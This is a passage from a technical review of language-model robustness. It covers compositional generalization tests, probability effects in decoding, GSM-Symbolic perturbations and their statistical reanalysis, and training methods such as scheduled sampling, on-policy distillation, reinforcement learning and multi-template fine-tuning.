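The bound is also of little use for new problems. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and half of the test problems are of a kind that never occurs in training. Then $\Delta$ is at least 0.5 and the middle term is at least 1, so the bound holds even if the model fails on every problem. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, but even without it the bound is consistent with any error rate when all the test problems are new, whether they differ from the training problems in one name or in every respect.

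Zhao and colleagues grade a problem's novelty by counting its new symbols, operations and combinations, and they measure differences in length and format separately. They derive an exponential fall in accuracy as novelty increases, but only by assuming that each new element independently lowers the chance of success by a fixed factor.

When a model's training data is unknown, researchers have to estimate how common a text is in it from other sources. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted phrases in C4, a large collection of web text, where "alphabetical order" occurs about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order". For whole sentences, they used the probability that GPT-2 assigns. Both are plausible guides to GPT-4's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can verify them.

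### Small models with known training data

Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given "APPL F1 F2", the network should write the intermediate result, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN. The share of fully correct outputs depended on which operations had occurred in training:

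| Operations in the test | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Same pair as in training | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one unseen operation | 0% |
| Two unseen operations | 0% |

The last two rows are weak evidence of poor reasoning. If F2 never occurs in training, the network has no way to learn what the symbol means, and a person in the same position couldn't answer either.

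The second row is a fairer test. When the training data contained every pair except F1 followed by F1, the networks always wrote the correct intermediate result but almost always gave a wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the networks copied the most similar pattern in the training data, F1 followed by F2. F2 always followed an F1 in first place during training, so a network could learn to apply F2 without reading the second symbol. This resembles the shortcut in the star-graph task, which also worked on all the training data.

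A network can also get the right answer without following the instructions. Networks trained only on F1 followed by F2 always gave the right answer when the instructions reversed the order, but their intermediate results were always wrong. The order does not affect the final string, so they could still produce it using the order they had learned.

Changes in length had an equally severe effect. Networks trained on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem but none with two, three, five or six letters. They added or dropped letters to reach four, the only length in their training data. Performance improved when the researchers grouped and cut the training text so that its effective length varied.

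Small networks may not represent large ones, but Zhao and colleagues also tested networks with up to 3 billion parameters. They then further trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. On a new pair of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, neither model solved any problems with one operation, and they scored 0% and 0.3% respectively on problems with three.

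Size alone therefore doesn't prevent the failure, but the larger models received equally narrow training for this task. The experiment did not test whether training on a huge variety of tasks, as general-purpose models receive, would help. The networks did learn a new combination quickly when examples of it made up only 0.015% of the data for further training.

Some changes meant to test format also change the question. With noise in 5% of the prompt, LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen3-14B's to 10%, but some of this noise deleted or replaced letters and operations.

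### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues tested large models on tasks where probability should not matter. In one, GPT-4 had to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Each coded sentence has only one correct solution. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of improbable ones. The researchers made the improbable sentences by replacing some words in ordinary ones with unlikely words and then shuffling the word order. With 100 sentences in each set, the difference is more than six standard errors.

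Shuffled sentences might be harder to decode for other reasons, so the researchers also made pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. One pair is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and the same sentence with "owl" in place of "own". In code, these words are "bja" and "bjy", and both take three steps to decode. GPT-4 decoded "bjy" as "own". Across the altered sentences, it wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one.

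McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code}) \propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the model decodes well but not perfectly, so that the code favors the right word over the wrong one by 200 to 1. Suppose also that "own" is 500 times as likely as "owl" in this position in ordinary text. When the code is "bja", both factors favor "own", and the odds are 100,000 to 1. When it is "bjy", the code favors "owl", but the combined odds still favor "own" by 2.5 to 1. The model decodes equally well in both cases but gets only the likely answer right. With perfect decoding, the likelihood of each word in ordinary text would have no effect.

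This explanation predicts that the model should favor likely answers more when it decodes badly, and GPT-4's errors fit that prediction. Its rot-13 answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text, compared with 68.4 for the much rarer 10-place shift. Some of its answers for the 10-place shift were famous quotations, including the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

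GPT-4 had the same difficulty with other tasks, and it also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones:

| Comparison | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring reversed word order, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin, by probability of the answer | 83% | 28% |
| Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, or by 7/5 and adding 31 | 33% | 0% |

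The first formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no special use. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and those two orders appear at similar rates in the web text, which suggests that reverse sorting is not harder in itself.

These scores come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, run at temperature 0 and mostly without step-by-step reasoning. McCoy and colleagues note that better prompting can raise accuracy substantially, and they claim only that unlikely answers are harder than likely ones. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models that reason before they answer.

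### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. If a model had memorized the published problems, its score should fall on the new versions. They also made problems longer by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, and in another set they added a clause that doesn't. Four of the 25 models scored as follows, in percent:

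| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 63 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92 | 88 | 81 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 94 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 77 |

Some other rows of the full results look unreliable. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B have identical scores and standard deviations on four of the five altered sets, although their scores differ by 13 points on the original problems.

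Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the drop from new names and numbers was statistically significant for almost all the models they tested. They compared the average score on 50 new sets with the original score, which they treated as exact. By this test, any gap above about 0.8 points would be significant for Phi-3-mini. But the original problems are also just one set of 100, and Phi-3-mini's scores on the new sets had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Even if the original set were no easier than the others, Phi-3-mini would score as high as its original 85% on about one set in 14.

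For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the center of the scores on the new versions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be slightly easier, every model would tend to score higher on them. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under a two-sample test proposed by Ivanova and colleagues in 2025.

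A reanalysis from 2026 found that the original problems do contain smaller numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and fitted this formula to each model's answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{new} + \beta_2\,\gamma + u_{\text{template}}$$

Here "new" is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and $u$ allows some templates to be harder than others. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits, so adding a digit to one of them raises $\gamma$ by about 1.

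Without the $\gamma$ term, the new versions had a significant effect on only eight of the 20 models, before any correction for multiple tests. Adding the term made the effect non-significant for four of those eight. Five of the eight also showed no significant effect under any of four other prompt formats. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, since 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. But the study undermines the claim that nearly all models lose accuracy because they cannot reason.

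In the tests by Długosz and colleagues, large numbers no longer had a significant effect when the models produced code instead of written solutions, leaving the arithmetic to the computer. But *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a code-based method was the least robust on the same problems. The paper's explanation is that if a model makes a mistake in translating the problem into code, the computer will accurately carry out the wrong calculation.

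Another method, *GSM-SEM* (2026), changes the content of a problem but keeps its final answer. New tests are easy to produce because nobody has to work out new answers, but a model that has memorized the original answer could still benefit from it.

### Longer problems and irrelevant clauses

In one template, a call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs \$31. One added clause lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to \$24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills above \$10, which brings the cost to \$18.

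Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding a second clause to a problem lowered accuracy more than adding the first, and took this as a sign of pattern matching. But they note that a clause doesn't always add one step. The second clause may have lowered accuracy more because it added more work. Even in 2024, o1-preview lost no accuracy on the longer problems.

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted five and answered 185. Showing Llama-3-8B eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause didn't restore its accuracy, although some weaker models improved a lot.

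Some of these clauses could be read as relevant. Another problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but "if" suggests that it matters, so a person, too, might calculate the difference for the food that is left. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is uncertain how much of the loss comes from unclear questions, though the kiwi problem shows that ambiguity can't explain all of it.

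### How much remains in newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic. Stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording. Their accuracy collapsed on questions that can't be answered, where the correct response is to say so, and especially on those with an impossible premise.

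Changing names and numbers already had little effect on the best models of 2024, and making problems longer had no effect on o1-preview. Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and did not include problems with added irrelevant clauses, so their results don't show how current reasoning models handle irrelevant information. o1-preview scored 77% on such problems, but it is a model from 2024.

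### Changing the problem and the decoding together

Testing whether the two weaknesses compound requires running both familiar and unfamiliar problems at a low and a high temperature. Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature from almost zero to 1 in their tests of new operations and found the same pattern throughout. However, accuracy on the new operations was already close to zero, so a higher temperature could hardly lower it further.

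*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) avoids this problem. It asked four recent open-weight models 1,094 questions about little-known facts, at temperatures 0 and 1 with everything else fixed. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. In Qwen3.6-35B, it was 15.8% at temperature 0 and 16.0% at 1. These models were therefore not sensitive to an ordinary temperature, even on rare facts. The comparison included no common facts and no temperature above 1, where many models begin to fail even on familiar problems.

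*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measured the chance of solving each question at different temperatures and found that harder questions are less likely to share a good temperature. The trend is weak, and using several temperatures usually brought only a modest gain over one well-chosen temperature. A question can also be hard even if it resembles the training data.

The clearest signs of compounding are that reasoning models loop more on hard problems under greedy decoding and that long prompts make retrieval less accurate at high temperatures. The effect could be different when the answer is unfamiliar. In the "owl" example, the model gives the right word a probability of 29%. Greedy decoding never picks it because another word is more likely, while sampling at temperature 1 picks it 29% of the time. Sampling also adds a risk of error at each of the other words, so a higher temperature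 could make the whole sentence more or less accurate.

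## Training experiments that try to remove the weakness

If models are fragile because they train only on text from the dataset (exposure bias), training them on text they generated should make them more robust. A clean test would change only the source of the prefixes. Most methods researchers have tried also change what the model learns to predict, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that exposure bias was the cause.

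### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed the first well-known remedy, scheduled sampling. When the training sentence is "The ferry leaves at noon from pier two", the procedure handles each word as follows:

1. The computer flips a weighted coin. With probability $\epsilon$, the model receives the true previous word as input.
2. Otherwise, the computer draws a word from the model's own probabilities for that position and feeds it in instead.
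3. The model predicts the next word, and the loss compares this prediction with the next word of the training sentence, whichever input the model received.

At first $\epsilon$ is close to 1, because an untrained model would produce random words. It then falls as training goes on. One of their schedules sets it after $i$ updates to

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

With $k$ = 1,000, the share of true words is 99.9% at the start, 50% after about 6,900 updates and 4% after 10,000.

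They tested the method on captions for 5,000 images, scoring the overlap with human captions (BLEU-4):

| Words the model received in training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the true ones | 28.8 |
| Scheduled mix of true words and its own | 30.6 |
| Scheduled mix of true words and random ones | 29.2 |
| Always its own | 11.2 |

The row with random words is a useful control because random words disturb the prefix without resembling the model's own mistakes. They brought only 0.4 of the 1.8 points, which suggests that practice on its own words helped the model, although the table gives no margins of error. Flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per word worked about as badly as always using the model's own words.

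The method's third step has a flaw. If the training sentence begins "The ferry leaves at noon from" and the model draws "least" instead of "noon", the target for the next word is still "from". The model therefore learns to write "The ferry leaves at least from".

Ferenc Huszár showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that this flaw remains even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all texts are "departs noon" and half are "arrives six". When the model receives "departs" as input, there are two cases. If it is the true first word, the next word is always "noon". If the model drew it, the training text may be either one, so the next word is "noon" only half the time. The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches these frequencies:

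$$Q(\text{noon}\mid\text{departs}) = \epsilon + \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}$$

With $\epsilon$ = 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, the model learns the correct probability of 1 and so learns both texts perfectly. With $\epsilon$ = 0.5, it learns 0.75, so a quarter of its texts mix up the two sentences. With $\epsilon$ = 0, it ignores its first word.

This may be one reason for the score of 11.2, though Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning from a model that can't yet produce good text. The flaw probably affects captions less at moderate values of $\epsilon$, because the image already limits what each word can be.

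### Rewards, penalties and adversaries

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the misplaced target by rewarding the whole output for its overlap with a reference text. With greedy decoding, their models beat several baselines on translation, summarization and captioning. The results were closer when the baselines used beam search. The model was trained on its own text and also trained to maximize the score used in the test, so the improvement could come from either change.

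Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2020), targets repetition directly. At each step it adds a penalty for a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens:

$$L_t = -\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p(c\mid w_{<t})\big)$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the penalty is 0.11 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 2.3 for one with a probability of 0.9. In the token-level version, the prefixes come from the training text, and $C_t$ contains the words that have already occurred, except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and the penalty applies to tokens that complete a repeated phrase.

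When an ordinary model continued Wikipedia text with greedy decoding, about 44% of the four-token sequences in its output were repeats. The token-level penalty lowered this to 28%, the sequence-level penalty to 14%, and both together to 6%. The rate in human text is below 1%.

The token-level result is more informative about the cause of repetition. The model repeated itself much less even though it never saw its own text during that training, so at least part of the repetition can be reduced without addressing exposure bias. The larger effect of the sequence-level penalty doesn't prove that exposure bias is the cause, because that training uses prefixes the model wrote but also penalizes the exact repetitions it should avoid.

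Text GANs (generative adversarial networks) depart furthest from teacher forcing. A generator is trained to produce texts that a second network cannot distinguish from human ones. Early papers reported that GANs produced better text than ordinary models. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Caccia and colleagues pointed out that those comparisons ran each model at a single temperature. A model can look better simply because it produces safer, less varied text. When they varied the temperature and plotted quality against diversity, ordinary models offered the better trade-off. They concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of training a GAN on text. The result is stronger evidence against the early comparisons than against the importance of exposure bias, since a GAN could fail for many reasons.

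### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also fixes the misplaced target, with the help of a teacher model. The student writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$. At every position, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the average distance $D$ between the two:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim \text{student}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i}),\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

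If the student has written "The ferry leaves at least", the teacher might now suggest "twice", which fits. A student that matches its teacher after every prefix has a loss of zero, so Huszár's objection does not apply.

In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), Thinking Machines Lab used the reverse KL divergence as the distance. Each token the student writes then earns a score of

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

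Suppose the teacher gives "noon" a probability of 0.50 and "least" 0.05, while the student gives them 0.45 and 0.10. The student scores +0.11 for writing "noon" and −0.69 for writing "least". Both scores push the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab extrapolated that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed around two million answers to reach 70%. The two methods differ in their feedback as well as their prefixes. In ordinary fine-tuning the student learns from one written answer, whereas in on-policy distillation the teacher scores every token of every attempt.

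Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They could keep the teacher and the distance measure fixed and vary only the share of training texts that the student had written. Students generally did better with their own text than with a fixed collection. Of all the remedies here, this comes closest to isolating the effect of true prefixes. However, they measured output quality under the usual settings and did not test whether the student copes better when the temperature changes.

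### When a model is its own teacher

A strong teacher may not exist, and running one takes a lot of compute. Self-distillation instead uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The teacher's input includes the problem and a reference solution, while the student's includes only the problem.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested this method on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used 120 competition problems with eight answers each, and repeated the test of four models at a second temperature:

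| Model | Temperature | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.6 | 33.96% | 35.31% | +1.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 38.12% | 36.67% | −1.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.7 | 48.54% | 50.00% | +1.46 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.0 | 49.17% | 48.75% | −0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.6 | 39.48% | 40.83% | +1.35 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 41.88% | 38.02% | −3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.6 | 75.42% | 65.83% | −9.59 |
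| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.0 | 76.04% | 66.77% | −9.27 |

Three small gains turned into losses at temperature 1, but the gains themselves may be noise. With three different seeds, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 33.96%, 35.10% and 35.31%, a range as large as its gain from training. The standard deviation between these seeds is about 0.7 points, so a comparison of four such scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. By that measure, only OLMo-3-7B-Instruct clearly became more sensitive to temperature, with a swing of 5.2 points from gain to loss. The other two swings, 2.8 and 1.9 points, could be due to chance.

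The thinking model's loss is far too large to be noise, and it is almost the same at both temperatures. Its average answer grew from 22,800 tokens to 43,400. The accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 80.6% to zero, and every answer ran to 81,920 tokens, evidently the length limit. Training on its own text caused this endless output, which such training is supposed to prevent.

Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored lower when it was trained on longer texts of its own. It scored 62.3% before training, 63.3% after training on texts of up to 128 tokens, 57.9% with up to 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with up to 6,144. If exposure bias were the main problem, training on longer texts should have helped more.

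The training may have failed because the teacher's feedback weakened as answers got longer. In answers by Qwen3-1.7B, teacher and student preferred different tokens at 9.7% of positions in the first 128 tokens, but at only 3.7% after 4,096 tokens. The teacher is a copy of the student, and once it has read thousands of tokens of the student's reasoning, it mostly continues in the same way, so it gives the least correction where errors have had the most time to build up. A better teacher might still correct the student at that point, so the failure is weak evidence against exposure bias itself.

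The reference solution also mattered less than expected. In one test, the copy received only a final answer. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when those answers were right and to 42.2% when they were systematically wrong, so the gain did not come from access to the correct answer.

Another experiment tested whether a mismatch between training and test temperatures limited accuracy. By default, the student's sampling and the teacher's probabilities both used a temperature of 1.1, while the test used 0.6. Setting both to 0.6 left Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy almost unchanged (35.4% against 35.3%) and shortened its answers by about a tenth, so the mismatch had not limited this model's accuracy.

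### Reinforcement learning on changed tasks

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but with a different signal. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, draws several answers to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$\hat A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

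Li and colleagues applied both methods to a Qwen3-4B model that had learned from written solutions and solved 34.7% of the problems. It solved 33.7% after GRPO and 2.0% after self-distillation. Since both methods use the model's own text, the quality of the signal must account for much of the difference. But GRPO needs much more compute. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, 50 updates took 114 GPU-hours with GRPO and 0.66 with self-distillation, for similar gains of 3 to 4 points.

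The best-known claim about robustness comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards into 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt said so. In another task the model followed directions through a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Success on the changed tasks was:

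| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

These are large differences, but the two kinds of training differed in several ways. The reinforcement-learning model generated its own attempts, was trained to produce correct results rather than particular solutions, and could revise an answer after feedback from a checking program.

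*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) replied that the fine-tuning data caused the failure. If every training prompt contains the same rule, the model can answer correctly without using the rule, much as Zhao and colleagues' small networks could apply a familiar second operation without using its symbol. When the training prompts contained varied rules, fine-tuned models followed new ones well. With worked reasoning added to the training answers, they matched or beat reinforcement learning on harder problems too. The improved fine-tuning still used true prefixes, so those prefixes did not cause the original failure in this test.

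In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal investigated why models forget fewer of their old skills after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Two differences could explain this. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own text, and it also learns from wrong answers, which fine-tuning leaves out. To isolate the effect of the text's source, they added a method that uses the model's own text but only its correct answers, and another that uses fixed texts but includes wrong answers. The first forgot as little as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the second forgot about as much as fine-tuning.

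They argue that a model already assigns high probability to its own correct answers, so training on them changes it little. In a small artificial task, they wrote fixed training answers that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point, and fine-tuning on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own text helped by limiting how much the model changed, which is a different benefit from learning to recover from mistakes.

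### Sharper probabilities and lost variety

Reinforcement learning usually lowers the entropy of a model's output because it raises the probability of answers that succeed. This alone would make the model less sensitive to temperature. In the earlier example, the right token had a probability of 0.9, 10,000 wrong tokens shared the rest, and the chance of sampling the right token fell to 39% at temperature 1.3. If training first raises the right token's probability to 0.999, that chance is still 96% at temperature 1.3. It falls to 24% at temperature 2, so the sharper model also fails, but at a higher temperature.

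A model trained to tolerate high temperatures may not be any better at recovering from a bad token. Multiplying all of a model's token scores by 1.3 would make it behave at temperature 1.3 exactly as it used to at 1.0. To find out whether training did more than rescale the scores, researchers need to compare models at equal entropy instead of equal temperature. They need to do the same for Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1, which share a base model but differ in how well they tolerate a temperature of 1.3.

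Training on self-written text does not always sharpen a model's output. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model that had also gone through GRPO collapsed during self-distillation, and its entropy tripled from 0.41 to 1.29. The released Qwen3-4B had a moderate drop in performance under the same training, and its entropy stayed near 0.2. Li and colleagues suggest treating a joint rise in entropy and update size as an early warning of collapse.

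Sharpening makes a model's outputs less varied. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. With 100 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. If training concentrates its output on a more common but wrong approach, that chance can drop to zero even while the average success rate per attempt over all problems rises.

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that models solved more problems with a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models solved more when given many attempts. Raising the trained models' temperature until their entropy matched the originals' narrowed this gap only slightly. Lower entropy therefore explains part of the lost variety, and users can't recover the rest by raising the temperature.

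### How separate engines bring the mismatch back

When one program generates the training text and another computes the updates, rounding reintroduces a small mismatch between them, like the one that made the reward collapse when Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model. Li and colleagues, for example, used separate programs, generating text with vLLM or SGLang and training with PyTorch.

Small differences add up over a long answer. If the two programs' probabilities for a token typically differ by 1% in a random direction, the probabilities of a 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. An update that ignores this treats some answers as more or less typical of the model than they are. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by

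$$\frac{p_{\text{training engine}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{p_{\text{sampling engine}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

so a token with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50 counts 1.04 times.

Decoding settings can create a much larger gap between training and use than rounding does. In the GRPO runs by Li and colleagues, the model generated its training answers at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, so those answers almost never contained unlikely tokens. Sampling from the same model later at temperature 1 without truncation will produce prefixes that it was not trained on, as also happens after training with teacher forcing.

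### Training on many wordings

Training a model to be robust to wording requires varying the prompt while keeping the answer the same. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared several ways to do this. He trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets of other kinds with new templates.

He mainly measured how much a model's score on a single question varies between templates. If the model answers correctly with a share $p$ of the templates and scores zero with the rest, the variance is $p(1-p)$, so a question that the model fails with one template in ten has a variance of 0.09. He excluded questions that the model fails with every template, because a model that is always wrong would otherwise look perfectly stable.

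This measure detects changes that comparing templates' overall scores misses. On average, that comparison hid 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst templates, because different questions had different best templates.

The simplest method mixes all the templates at random during training. Sadrieh also developed a way to combine what the model learns from each template. Training adjusts every parameter by a gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change. If three templates give a parameter gradients of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, ordinary training averages them to +0.13. His method first discards the smallest gradients of each template, then determines which direction has the larger total, here plus, and averages only the gradients that agree with it, giving +0.4. The results, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones, were:

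| Model | Training | Mean score | Score with the worst template | Variance per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | One template | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | All templates mixed | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Merged gradients | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | One template | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | All templates mixed | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Merged gradients | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.056 |
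| Llama-3.1-8B | One template | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All templates mixed | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Merged gradients | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | One template | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | All templates mixed | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | Merged gradients | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.034 |

Mixing the templates raised the mean score of every model by one to four points. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since training on five wordings of each question also means about five times as many updates. However, Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gain in early trials.

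Merging the gradients roughly halved the variance in the two small models. A control run with the same batches and ordinary averaging had a variance of 0.119 for Llama-3.2-1B, so the merging rule must be responsible. Merging lowered this model's accuracy by about two points compared with mixing, and did not improve results on the worst template.

But the halving depends on how he scored the answers. When he checked which possible answer the model assigned the highest probability, the variance for Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 0.165 to 0.151, and for Qwen3-0.6B it hardly changed. Merging may therefore have made the form of the written answers more consistent without making the model's choice between them much more consistent.

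The advantage mostly disappeared in the two larger models, and Qwen3-8B lost five points of accuracy. Sadrieh suspects the training method, because he trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) in these models but all the parameters in the small ones. Size and method changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. He also generated every answer with greedy decoding, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that became steadier across wordings stays steady at temperature 1.

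Two older methods that reward consistency directly did less well. One, PPCL, penalizes differences between a model's output probabilities for two wordings of the same question. In the Llama models, it reduced these differences on the kinds of tasks and templates used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. PPCL had the lowest variance of all methods on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.022, but it did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models.
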